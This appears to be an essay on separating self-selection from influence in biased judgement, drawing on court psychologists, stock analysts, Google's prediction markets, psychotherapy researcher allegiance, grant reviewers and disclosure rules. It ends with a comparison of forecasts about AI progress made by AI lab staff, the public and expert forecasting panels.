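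The refusals had a similarly small effect. Neal reports a d of 0.34 between experts who would take some capital work and those who would take none, and 0.46 when the first group includes only those who would work for anyone. The averages and spreads in the paper imply 0.41 and 0.54; the published figures match a shortcut that assumes equal group sizes. Since only a fifth of the experts refused all capital work, leaving them out raises average support from 3.08 to 3.19, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

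The gap between the psychologists and other people was much larger. In the studies that developed the scale, participants averaged 4.83, and those with postgraduate education averaged 4.14. The gap could come from selection into the profession or from working in it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two.

None of this shows that anyone's scores are biased. An expert who strongly opposes the death penalty and works only for the defence might still score a file exactly as a supporter would. We would need to know how strongly attitudes correlate with scores, and Neal didn't ask anyone to score a case. Neal does cite studies in which attitudes to the death penalty affected how psychologists saw hypothetical death-row inmates. But in Murrie's experiment, the experts' attitudes to sex offenders didn't account for the gap between the two sides' scores.

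Even if attitudes and scores correlated perfectly, a difference of 0.12 in attitudes would produce a difference of only 0.12 in scores. So the experts' own choices of client, at least as they described them to Neal, could not rival an influence of 0.85, but selection by lawyers could. Suppose each lawyer picks from the half of the willing experts whose attitudes suit the client. The averages of the two halves of a bell curve are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so if attitudes and scores correlate at 0.3, the experts on the two sides would differ by about 0.5 in their scores before anyone had paid them.

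Selection and influence both operate in real trials. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, start from the finding that experts for the state reported much higher PCL-R scores than defence experts did in cases about confining sex offenders. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* gives the agreement between opposing evaluators in one set of trials as 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Subtracting the experimental gap from the gap in real trials and attributing the remainder to selection would probably overstate selection, because a real client exerts more pressure than a 15-minute talk does. The 0.39 can't serve as the starting figure either, because it reflects both experts' lean toward one side and ordinary variation in their scoring.

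### Analysts who cover what they like

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings, recommend shares to investors and choose, within limits, which companies to cover. McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied those choices in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) describes a sample of 523 analysts at 129 firms, covering 3,774 companies. The analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to stop when their information turned unfavourable.

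Published opinion can be too favourable even if all of it is sincere, as with a poll of Maria's colleagues. An analyst who loses faith in a share stops writing about it, so her last published view of it is still favourable.

Companies that the analysts had just started covering earned a higher return on shareholders' capital than companies they already covered. Companies that they dropped earned less, and companies that none of them covered earned least. So an investor could learn something from how many analysts covered a company.

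This is the best evidence of self-selection among the analyst studies, but it doesn't show that the selection was free of influence. McNichols suggests several reasons for it. Analysts gain a reputation by spotting winners. Good news also brings in more trades than bad news, because anyone can buy a share but mostly current owners sell it. And an analyst who publishes bad news may annoy the company's managers, who supply information and might become clients of the bank. An analyst who stays silent for this last reason is responding to influence. The delays fit that explanation too, since the median time between downgrades was 127 days, compared with 98 days between upgrades. The release includes no estimate of how much of the analysts' overoptimism comes from their choice of companies, so we can't compare this selection with the effect of a sponsor.

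### Analysts whose bank has a client

When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to arrange the sale. The bank also employs analysts who may then recommend those shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts who helped to win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't, and an internal memo at Morgan Stanley described a policy of making no negative or controversial comments about clients.

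American rules kept underwriters from commenting on a new share for its first 25 days. In the month after that, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Over the two years from the first day of trading, the shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts returned over 50 percentage points less than those recommended by the other analysts. Some of this gap opened before the recommendations, because the underwriters' choices had on average been falling in the previous 30 days while the others had been rising.

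Investors discounted the underwriters' advice. A share rose by 2.7% on average when its own underwriter recommended it and by 4.4% when another firm did, so the response to the conflicted recommendation was about 60% as large. Michaely and Womack conclude from the later returns that the discount was too small. Investors may not always apply such a discount. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) found that investors responded similarly to the strongest recommendations from lead underwriters and from unaffiliated analysts.

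To test whether the bias comes from influence, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 banks, the recommendations of clients did worse. This rules out the explanation that underwriting banks simply employ bad or excitable analysts.

But it doesn't rule out selection, because companies choose their underwriters. In surveys that Michaely and Womack cite, about 75% of executives said the research department's quality and the analyst's reputation were key factors in that choice. If a company asks several banks and picks the one whose analyst is most optimistic about it, that analyst will on average be too optimistic about the company, even if nobody pressed her and she is realistic about every other company. The same problem arises with researchers who test a treatment they believe in.

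The fall in price before the recommendation looks more like influence, since Michaely and Womack had predicted that underwriters would try to support clients whose shares were falling. But a sincere admirer would also find a share more attractive after its price had fallen. The study is strong evidence that underwriters' recommendations deserve a discount, but it can't show how much of that discount is due to selection and how much to influence.

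### Two tongues

One way to detect deliberate influence is to compare what the same person says in two places, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) did with analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, but a strategic analyst has reason to pair a high recommendation with a low forecast. Small investors tend to follow the recommendation, while the company's managers may prefer a low forecast because the company looks good when its earnings beat it. According to the summary in Li and Xing's *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (2019), some analysts did issue relatively high recommendations and relatively low earnings forecasts for the same company on the same day.

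A single favourable recommendation paired with a low earnings forecast doesn't prove much about whether an analyst is sincere or strategic. Suppose half of the analysts who overrate a share are sincere and half are strategic. Suppose also that the sincere ones issue a low forecast with their recommendation 20% of the time, perhaps because they expect a bad quarter followed by good years, and the strategic ones do so 70% of the time. After one such pair, the odds that the analyst is strategic are 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. After three pairs from the same analyst, if they are independent, the odds are about 43 to 1. After a single recommendation with a high forecast, the probability is 27%.

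The underwriters' analysts whom Lin and McNichols studied fit the strategic pattern, at least as a group. Their recommendations and growth forecasts were significantly more favourable than those of unaffiliated analysts, but their earnings forecasts generally weren't. This may be because earnings forecasts are tested within months, while growth forecasts can go untested for years. Murrie's experts likewise favoured their side more when using the tool that left more to judgment.

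Li and Xing found that speaking in two tongues made analysts' forecasts for the companies concerned less accurate, but helped the analysts keep their jobs or avoid demotion. So employers don't seem to have punished the practice, and may have rewarded it.

Another approach is to compare what analysts tell different audiences. McNichols speculated in 1997 that analysts might telephone bad news to large fund managers before the public heard it. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a similar tension in later research. In that research, analysts often publish overly optimistic recommendations that prompt small investors to trade, but give useful information to a smaller circle of fund managers through their social networks. Comparing the public and private messages about the same share would be a sharper test than comparing a recommendation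 with an earnings forecast, because both messages would address the same question, but outsiders rarely see the private one.

A consistency test distinguishes sincere people from strategic ones, but that is different from distinguishing selection from influence. Maria would pass because she says 2030 to everybody. Paul would also pass if lunch with his colleagues has really persuaded him. He would fail only if he privately expects 2040 and somebody could see evidence of it, such as how he is planning his pension. Failing is therefore good evidence of influence on what someone reports, but passing doesn't show how they formed their belief.

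### Employees who bet on their own company

From 2005, Google ran an internal prediction market in which employees bet an artificial currency on the company's affairs. A typical contract paid one unit if a project finished on time, so a price of 0.46 implied a 46% chance that it would. The currency bought tickets in a prize draw worth $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed 70,706 trades by 1,463 employees in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*.

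In markets with two possible outcomes, the outcome better for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only 20% of the time. (These averages count each trade once, so markets with more trades count for more.) There were only 50 such markets, but the 26-point gap is about four times its standard error. Cowgill and colleagues thought it unlikely that Google had merely had a disappointing run, because its share price more than tripled over the period and rose most in 2005, when the employees' bias was largest.

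The bias at Google depended on the topic. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that employees overpriced on-time completion of projects by about 24 points compared with a neutral outcome. Employees showed no clear bias about demand for Google's products, and they were too pessimistic by about 11 points about news from outside the company. If people had joined Google because they overrated its prospects in general, they should have overrated demand for its products as well. At Koch Industries, where 57 hand-picked employees bet mostly on things like commodity prices and elections, there was almost no bias towards outcomes that would help the firm.

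The outcomes that employees overrated were those under their own control. One possible explanation is that a team might have bet on meeting its own deadline to impress management, since the prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website. People on a project and their friends tended to take the optimistic side, though only the friends' tendency was statistically clear. These trades made up 10% of the total. Engineers, headquarters staff and longer-serving employees, who were also well informed, mostly traded in ways that offset them.

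Another explanation is that employees confused goals with forecasts. Google advised its staff to set targets that they would meet 65% of the time, and newcomers may not have realised how often they would miss them. Newer employees were more optimistic. On a scale from −1 (the worst outcome for Google) to +1 (the best), employees' positions were about 0.07 more optimistic for each year later they had joined. The difference was clearest for deadlines and demand.

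This is the opposite of what we would expect if working at Google gradually made people overrate it. Employees seem to have arrived optimistic and become less so, as they would if the company attracted optimists who then learned from experience. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that most recruits came straight from university, so they were new to work of any kind. The comparison is also between people who joined in different years, rather than between the same employees at different times. Those who joined after the share price had tripled may have differed from those who joined before.

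Google's market as a whole improved. In April 2005 it overpriced good outcomes by about 21 points compared with neutral ones, and by September 2007 this bias had disappeared. An outsider who kept subtracting the 2005 bias would have made the later prices less accurate. Part of the improvement came from selection, because traders who lost money were less likely to trade in a later quarter. Traders with good past returns tended to bet against optimistic outcomes. The number of bets someone had made had no clear effect on their optimism at Google, but in Ford's markets on weekly car sales, more practised traders bet more pessimistically. Cowgill and Zitzewitz take the results to show that people became better calibrated and that the less skilled left.

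Employees could win prize money and got quick feedback, which are favourable conditions for unlearning a bias. These conditions also required an employer willing to tolerate the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at different companies in which senior management had internal markets closed or restricted after the markets forecast trouble with a project.

One result isolates influence better than the others. When Google's share price rose by 2%, roughly a typical day's movement, the prediction market overpriced outcomes good for Google by a further 3 to 4 points, and the effect soon faded. The company had almost the same staff as the day before, so recruitment can't explain the change, though a different mix of employees may have chosen to trade. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the extra overpricing to company-wide swings in mood, but when employees own shares in the company,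 it is hard to separate good mood from the effect of ownership.

### Do any of these put the two on one scale?

Most of the comparisons isolate one of the two at best, and they express it in different units:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Court experts assigned to a side | Influence | d of up to 0.85 between the sides |
| Court experts' willingness to work for each side | Self-selection, in attitudes only | d of about 0.12 between the two pools |
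| Shares that analysts add and drop | Selection of published opinions, for mixed reasons | No estimate of its effect on forecasts |
| A bank's clients against its other recommendations | Neither | Clients did worse at 12 of 14 banks |
| Recommendations against same-day earnings forecasts | Deliberate influence on reports | Depends on how many analysts are sincere |
| Google's market after a 2% rise in its share price | Influence | 3 to 4 percentage points |

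A study of seating at Google comes closest to measuring selection and influence on a common scale. Employees who sat near each other tended to make the same bets. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that if a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. People on different floors of the same building agreed no more than people in different cities. Neighbours might agree because they persuade each other, as Paul's colleagues did at lunch, or because the company seats like-minded people together.

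Google moved its American staff about once every 90 days, which makes it possible to separate selection from influence. Selection would make an employee's bets resemble those of people who will sit nearby three months later, whereas influence would create the resemblance only after they became neighbours. With the fullest set of controls, the estimated effect of having sat close to someone on the same floor three months earlier was 0.40. The effect of being about to sit close to them was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09. By these estimates, influence was about five times as large as selection, though selection may have been zero.

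That ratio applies to a narrow question. For people who shared an office, further terms in the calculation partly cancel these effects, and the contrast is much weaker. The ratio also covers only selection by whoever planned the seating, among people who had already chosen to work at Google, so it doesn't measure selection into the company. And the bets were on side issues that people probably chatted about in spare moments, so a neighbour's opinion may count for less on a question that someone has thought about for years.

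A better experiment would be fairly simple to run with court experts. Researchers could ask each expert which side they would prefer to work for, then assign the sides at random as Murrie and colleagues did. Among experts assigned to the prosecution, the gap in checklist scores between those who had wanted the prosecution and those who had wanted the defence would measure self-selection. Among experts who had wanted the prosecution, the gap between those assigned to it and those assigned to the defence would measure influence. Both gaps would be on the same scale. The experiment would also test Neal's suspicion that selection and influence reinforce each other. If they do, influence should be stronger among experts who got the side they wanted.

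## Should researchers be marked down for believing in what they study?

Court experts and stock analysts usually have a client or employer who would like a particular answer, but researchers can favour an answer simply because they believe it. A psychologist who has spent twenty years developing a therapy and then tests it against a rival is in much the same position as Maria, and that trial may be the best evidence there is.

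Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this since the 1970s. *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Leykin and DeRubeis, 2009) defines a researcher's allegiance as a belief that one treatment is superior, which usually comes with a belief that the theory behind it is superior too. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* describes a survey of 1,198 trials in which coders found signs of allegiance in about 66% and rated only about 12% as free of it. Psychotherapy trials also can't blind the people giving the treatment, as drug trials normally do, because a therapist always knows which therapy she is giving.

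### Scoring a belief from a published paper

Researchers seldom declare their allegiance, so coders usually infer it from the published report of the trial. Goldberg and Tucker, in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, did this for 60 comparisons between mindfulness courses and other genuine therapies, with 5,627 patients in all. Two psychologists read only the introduction and methods of each report, and gave each treatment points:

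| What the report shows about a treatment | Points |
|---|---|
| An author developed it or advocates it | +1 |
| That author also supervised, extensively trained or served as its therapists | +1 |
| Its therapists got more training or supervision than the other treatment's | +1 |
| Its patients got more hours of face-to-face therapy | +1 |
| Its supervisor was not a recognised expert in it | −1 |
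| The authors removed or reordered parts of it in a harmful way | −1 |
| The authors barred its therapists from responding as a reasonable therapist would | −1 |

The trial's score is the points for mindfulness minus the points for the other treatment. Suppose a team developed its own mindfulness course, supervised the therapists and gave them extra training, while a non-expert supervised the other treatment. Mindfulness gets 3 points and the other treatment gets −1, so the trial scores 4. Scores in the sample ranged from −3 to 4.

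Only the first line of the table is about belief. The rest are about whether the trial was fair, and patients who get more hours of therapy may really recover better. Coders also give no points when a report doesn't mention an item, and many didn't. And researchers write their reports after seeing the results, so a team may sound keener on the treatment that did better. This last problem may not be serious, since Berman and others got similar results in an older review whether they coded allegiance from the trial report or from the researchers' earlier publications.

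*Researcher allegiance in research on psychosocial interventions* notes that there is no accepted way to measure allegiance. The people who measure it also have allegiances. According to the National Elf Service, Bruce Wampold, who developed one of the main coding schemes, champions the idea that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors and that allegiance explains any differences between them.

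### From 69% to 7%

The most famous figure comes from *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999), which reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. It measured allegiance from the published papers, from ratings by colleagues who knew the researchers well, and from the researchers' ratings of themselves. Together, these measures explained 69% of the variance in which treatment did better, a correlation of 0.83.

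That is probably far too high as a general estimate. Twenty-nine studies is a small sample, and the colleagues and the researchers presumably knew the trial results when they gave their ratings. A researcher whose trial strongly favoured a therapy may well have come to support it afterwards.

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses. The average correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its outcome was 0.26, so allegiance explained about 7% of the variance. They also scored the meta-analysts for allegiance to the idea of allegiance bias, and the correlation was larger when the meta-analysts believed in it.

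The 0.26 is a correlation across trials, so its meaning for patients depends on how much trials' results differ. Suppose the advantage of one therapy over another varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.4, measured in standard deviations of patients' outcomes. A trial whose researchers favour a therapy by one standard deviation more than average will then report a result about 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.10 better for that therapy. If the two therapies are equal, a random patient on the favoured one will appear to do better than a random patient on the other 53% of the time, instead of 50%. With Luborsky's correlation of 0.83, the figure would be 59%.

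Goldberg and Tucker's data give a similar figure. Each extra point of allegiance towards mindfulness went with a result 0.10 better for mindfulness, so one standard deviation of allegiance (1.3 points) went with a shift of about 0.13. This is small for a patient choosing between therapies, but it can decide which therapy wins a trial, because genuine therapies tend to differ so little. Mindfulness beat the other therapies by only 0.13 overall, and by an estimated 0.02 where allegiance was absent or balanced.

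Trials that compare a therapy with something weaker, such as a waiting list or usual care, show a similar pattern. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 of these trials. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when an author had an allegiance to it, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.66. If trials by researchers with no allegiance found that 30% of patients recovered without the therapy and 46% with it, trials by its supporters would report about 53% recovering with it. In the few meta-analyses where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, the ratio was 2.39, though the interval ran from 1.15 to 4.99.

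Newer results are mixed. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (2024) found no association in 17 trials of one trauma therapy. But few of the researchers had much allegiance, and the interval, from −0.05 to 0.19, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in mindfulness trials. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, re-examined 50 studies of humanistic therapy, which often served as the control treatment. Allegiance made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes, and they conclude there is no clear evidence of an effect.

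Their estimates look less reassuring than that conclusion. When researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy, its patients did 0.32 standard deviations worse than those in the other therapies. Without a clear allegiance against it, the gap was 0.13. At follow-up, the gaps were 0.37 and 0.16. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant only at follow-up, but it was nearly the same size both times, so it would be odd to believe in one and not the other.

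### When the researchers are right

None of these correlations shows that belief distorts results. Leykin and DeRubeis's central objection, which The Embassy of Good Science's *Intellectual conflicts of interest* also sets out, is that researchers may favour a treatment because it works. They have treated patients with it and read the earlier trials. If they are any good at judging therapies, the ones they favour should win more often even in fair trials. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) make a similar point in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, suggesting that "allegiance effect" may be a misnomer because it implies bias.

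An example shows what goes wrong if someone corrects for allegiance anyway. Suppose researchers test 100 new therapies against the usual one. Fifty are better by 0.4 standard deviations, and the other fifty are no better. From their experience with patients, the researchers come to favour 40 of the better therapies and 10 of the others. They then run unbiased trials, with no chance variation in the results.

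The 50 favoured therapies win by an average of 40 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.32, and the 50 that nobody favours win by 10 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.08. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from the researchers' knowledge of which therapies work better, but a statistician might call it allegiance bias and subtract it from every favoured therapy's result. The 40 favoured therapies that are better by 0.40 would then seem better by only 0.16, and the 10 that are equal would seem worse by 0.24.

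Now suppose that belief also inflates results by 0.10. The gap between favoured and other therapies grows to 0.34, and subtracting all of it still makes every favoured therapy look 0.24 worse than it is. Leaving the results alone would make the favoured therapies look only 0.10 better than they are. Subtracting the whole gap is better than doing nothing only if more than half of the gap is bias. Subtracting half of it, 0.17, would leave a smaller error here, 0.07, but only because the bias happens to be fairly close to half of the gap.

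This also affects how to read one of the field's best-known results. Winter (2010) observes in *allegiance revisited* that apparent differences between therapies may almost disappear after adjustment for allegiance. This can happen because of bias or because the researchers had judged the therapies well, so it doesn't show that the therapies were equal. In the example, adjustment brings the favoured therapies' average down to 0.08, the same as the others', even though half of the 100 therapies really are better.

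In Goldberg and Tucker's study, mindfulness did worse against therapies with an established evidence base than against other therapies, but researchers' allegiance to mindfulness was also lower in those trials. The established therapies may have been more effective, or the trials may have been fairer. When Goldberg and Tucker put both factors into one model using the full allegiance scores, neither was statistically significant. With a simpler score that recorded only which side the researchers favoured, allegiance remained significant and the type of comparison therapy did not, but Goldberg and Tucker acknowledge that the model may have had too little data to detect a real effect of therapy type.

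### Holding the treatments fixed

The objection is much weaker when every trial compares the same two therapies for the same disorder. The true difference between the therapies should then be about the same in every trial, so it can't explain why one therapy's supporters get better results for it than its opponents do.

In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) looked for cases like this and found 19 pairs of trials in which researchers with opposite allegiances had tested the same two therapies on the same disorder. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if one team concluded that its own therapy was superior and the other either concluded the same about its own or called the result a draw. Ten of the 19 pairs fitted. In the thesis behind the paper, *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), bias seemed evident in five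 of the seven closest matches, which leaves five of the 12 looser ones. True differences between the therapies seemed a better explanation for a minority of pairs.

Some pairs would fit this pattern by luck. Suppose one therapy really is better, and each trial has an even chance of detecting this and otherwise finds no difference. Even without bias, the better therapy's supporters will detect its advantage and its opponents will miss it in a quarter of pairs. That would account for about five of the 19 pairs. Ten or more would fit by luck only about 1% of the time, so the result is hard to dismiss, although 19 pairs are too few to estimate precisely how common the bias is.

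*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) was an earlier test, using 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that were assumed to be equally effective. If allegiance only reflected true differences, it should have predicted nothing, but it explained 12% of the variance. This test depends on the therapies really being equal, a position Wampold, a co-author, has long defended. The trials' results also differed little to begin with, so 12% is not a large effect in absolute terms.

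How supporters get better results matters too, because outsiders can sometimes check it. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), an analysis of 79 comparisons of treatments for depression and trauma, found a stronger link between allegiance and outcome when the trials had weak methods. If researchers simply knew which therapy was better, good trials should have shown the link at least as clearly as bad ones. The paper also traces part of the link to differences in the conceptual quality of the two treatments, which suggests that some researchers tested their favourite against a poor version of its rival.

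Dragioti and colleagues found something similar when they looked at whether researchers had checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended. Supporters' odds ratios were 1.54 times as large as other researchers' in trials without a check and 0.99 times as large in trials with one, though the interval for the second figure ran from 0.62 to 1.56. But they found no significant link with the trials' overall quality, so the evidence on trial quality isn't consistent.

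Some of the supporters' advantage may be real but hard to reproduce. People who believe in a therapy may deliver it better, and their patients may recover more often as a result. A hospital that wants to know how well the therapy will work with its own staff should still discount the result, but a patient who can be treated by the therapy's inventor doesn't need to.

These findings suggest that how much readers discount a believer's trial should depend more on how she ran it than on her belief. A trial in which the inventor's staff got twice as much training as the comparison staff deserves a much larger discount than one she ran with equal training and outside checks. Even the better-run trial probably deserves some discount, because readers can't see the trials she never published or the outcomes she measured but left out.

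### Who should run the trial?

Statistical adjustment is the cheapest remedy because it can use existing trials. It assumes that coders can score allegiance accurately and that researchers' preferences contain no information about which treatment is better. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* warns against the second assumption by distinguishing allegiance as a possible confound from allegiance as a proven cause.

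Another remedy is to have researchers with different allegiances run a trial together. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues did this for binge eating disorder in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (2011). They compared interpersonal therapy, guided self-help and a weight-loss programme at several sites, and found no sign that the treatments' relative results depended on the site. They conclude that a well-controlled trial needn't suffer from allegiance bias.

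With a mixed team, nobody has to guess how much of a belief is justified. If supporters at each of two sites inflate their own therapy's result by 0.10, the bias cancels in the average, and the sites' results differ by 0.20, so the trial also measures the bias. But this assumes that the two sides are equally biased. A trial just large enough to compare the treatments could also easily miss the 0.20 gap, because the standard error of the difference between two sites of equal size is twice that of their average.

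In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what would count as a fair version of each treatment. Goldberg and Tucker recommend that mindfulness researchers work with people who don't share their allegiance, ideally supporters of the rival therapy. This should prevent studies from testing poor versions of the rival therapy, which seem to explain part of the problem. The method depends on both sides being competent enough to spot each other's tricks, and on researchers who agree to collaborate being similar to those who refuse, who may be more partisan. It also doesn't correct for a belief that both sides share, such as too much confidence that therapy works at all.

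### Grant reviewers who know the field

A simpler remedy would be to exclude believers from judging altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has to decide how far to do this when it picks scientists to review grant applications. The people best able to judge a proposal often work on the same topic and would like that topic to get more money.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both more biased about projects in their own area and better informed about them. These effects are distinguishable because favouring an area raises the scores of its good and bad proposals equally, while knowing it better helps a reviewer tell them apart more accurately.

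Li estimates that, on balance, the benefits of expertise weakly dominate the harms of bias. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li wrote a little more strongly that the benefits "tend to dominate". Either way, replacing close reviewers with impartial ones might lead to worse funding decisions.

A biased reviewer can be more accurate than a neutral one. Suppose a specialist scores proposals out of 100 with a typical random error of 6 points, and adds 5 points to everything in her own area. Her typical error there is √(36 + 25) = 7.8 points. That is still smaller than the error of a neutral outsider who doesn't know the area and is typically off by 10 points. The outsider would be more accurate only if the specialist added more than 8 points. If the committee knew about the 5 points, it could subtract them and reduce her typical error to 6.

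This comparison leaves out how applicants respond. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. According to the American Economic Association, Li also worries that students from minorities or remote universities may never enter a field that looks like a closed club. So even if a panel of insiders picks well among the proposals it receives, those proposals could get worse over the years.

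### Should a belief go on the disclosure form?

Most journals ask authors to declare money from companies with an interest in the results, and many now ask about other interests too. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, cite a study in which 57% of a core set of clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of "non-financial conflict of interest". Bero and Grundy think this is a mistake. There is substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, and they argue that attention to personal beliefs and intellectual commitments distracts from this bias. They want stronger rules for financial conflicts, including action beyond disclosure, and a separate approach to other interests that aims at fair representation and accountability.

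One good reason to treat the two differently is that a sponsor's money pushes everyone it reaches in the same direction, producing a shared error. Researchers' beliefs can differ, and a field with supporters of every therapy may get roughly the right answer overall even if each trial is slightly biased. But this depends on who is in the field. Of the 41 meta-analyses that Dragioti and colleagues first judged eligible, nine contained only trials by the therapy's supporters, with none from the other side to balance them.

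Dragioti and colleagues call allegiance a non-financial conflict of interest and say its effect is comparable to that of financial conflicts, which more than double the odds of a positive result. This comparison is misleading and doesn't show that belief is as harmful as money. The doubling refers to how often whole studies come out positive, while their figure for allegiance refers to how much better patients seem to do within a trial.

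Belief and financial interest are also hard to separate in practice. A handout that Grundy prepared for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists interests that people have called non-financial. They include industry-sponsored meals and testing your own therapy, especially if you sell accredited training, books or manuals for it. The psychotherapy coders give a point to anyone who developed a treatment, so some of what they measure as belief may be income. Grundy, Mayes and colleagues (2020), in *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand*, later studied the range of things that biomedical researchers mean by "conflict of interest".

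Ioannidis and Trepanowski (2018), in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research*, argue for wider disclosure in a field where almost everyone has a personal stake, since everyone eats. They point out that most single foods have tiny or non-existent effects on health and that researchers rely heavily on observational data, so a small bias can decide whether a food looks healthy or harmful. They recommend that authors disclose strong beliefs and highly committed diets. Sharma (2018), an obesity researcher, agrees. DiChristina, in a later discussion of whether nutrition scientists should reveal what they eat, describes how Ioannidis has also advocated a registry of conflicts of interest.

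*Are disclosures in nutrition research really any different* (2018), a reply in the *British Journal of Nutrition*, argues that nutrition scientists shouldn't be held to a higher standard than others, because conflicts of interest affect other fields in the same way. Someone who accepts this argument could just as well ask every field to disclose more.

Readers would learn from a disclosure which way an author leans, but not how far, or whether the belief is justified. If they learn that a nutrition scientist is vegan, they might assume that her diet shaped her findings, though she may have become vegan because of what she found. If she also disclosed when she became vegan, readers could check which came first.

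## How far do AI lab staff differ from outside forecasters, and why?

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about AI, and the two groups gave very different answers about the future. The figures of 91% and 39% for a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 come from these polls. But two research projects compared people in the AI industry with economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and found hardly any difference. The polls and the projects asked different people different questions, which explains much of this conflict but probably not all of it.

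### Anthropic's staff and the public

Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the two polls' methods. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff from 9 to 12 August, and 1,334 people answered, with every department represented.

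Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and the question was about technical ability alone, whether or not anyone would use AI for the task. They largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed only about later years.

On average, staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed US adults expected 28%. Sacher and colleagues report that over half of staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work. These gaps partly reflect the different jobs the two groups do. A programmer and a nurse could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers about their own work. The Nobel question gives a fairer comparison because it is the same for everyone.

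Both polls have flaws, but these are too small to explain a gap of 52 points. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to Nolan, so perhaps a quarter of the staff answered, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. But even if only 70% of the staff who didn't answer expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure for the whole staff would be about 76%.

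The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these answers. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". If 21% of adults had answered "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them leaned towards yes, counting them as yes would raise the public's figure from 39% to 52%.

The widest gap is in economic growth. The median staff member's answers imply US growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years, which has never happened, as Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*. The researchers calculated these rates by entering each person's answers about AI into Anthropic's own economic model, so they are not growth forecasts made by the respondents themselves. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed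 most to the gap.

### Two panels that found little difference

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports growth forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official projections. Forecasts differed much less between groups than within them.

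The other panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers its first three waves, beginning in June 2025. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The researchers compared each pair of expert groups on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so the researchers concluded that the expert groups, including industry professionals, largely predicted similar futures.

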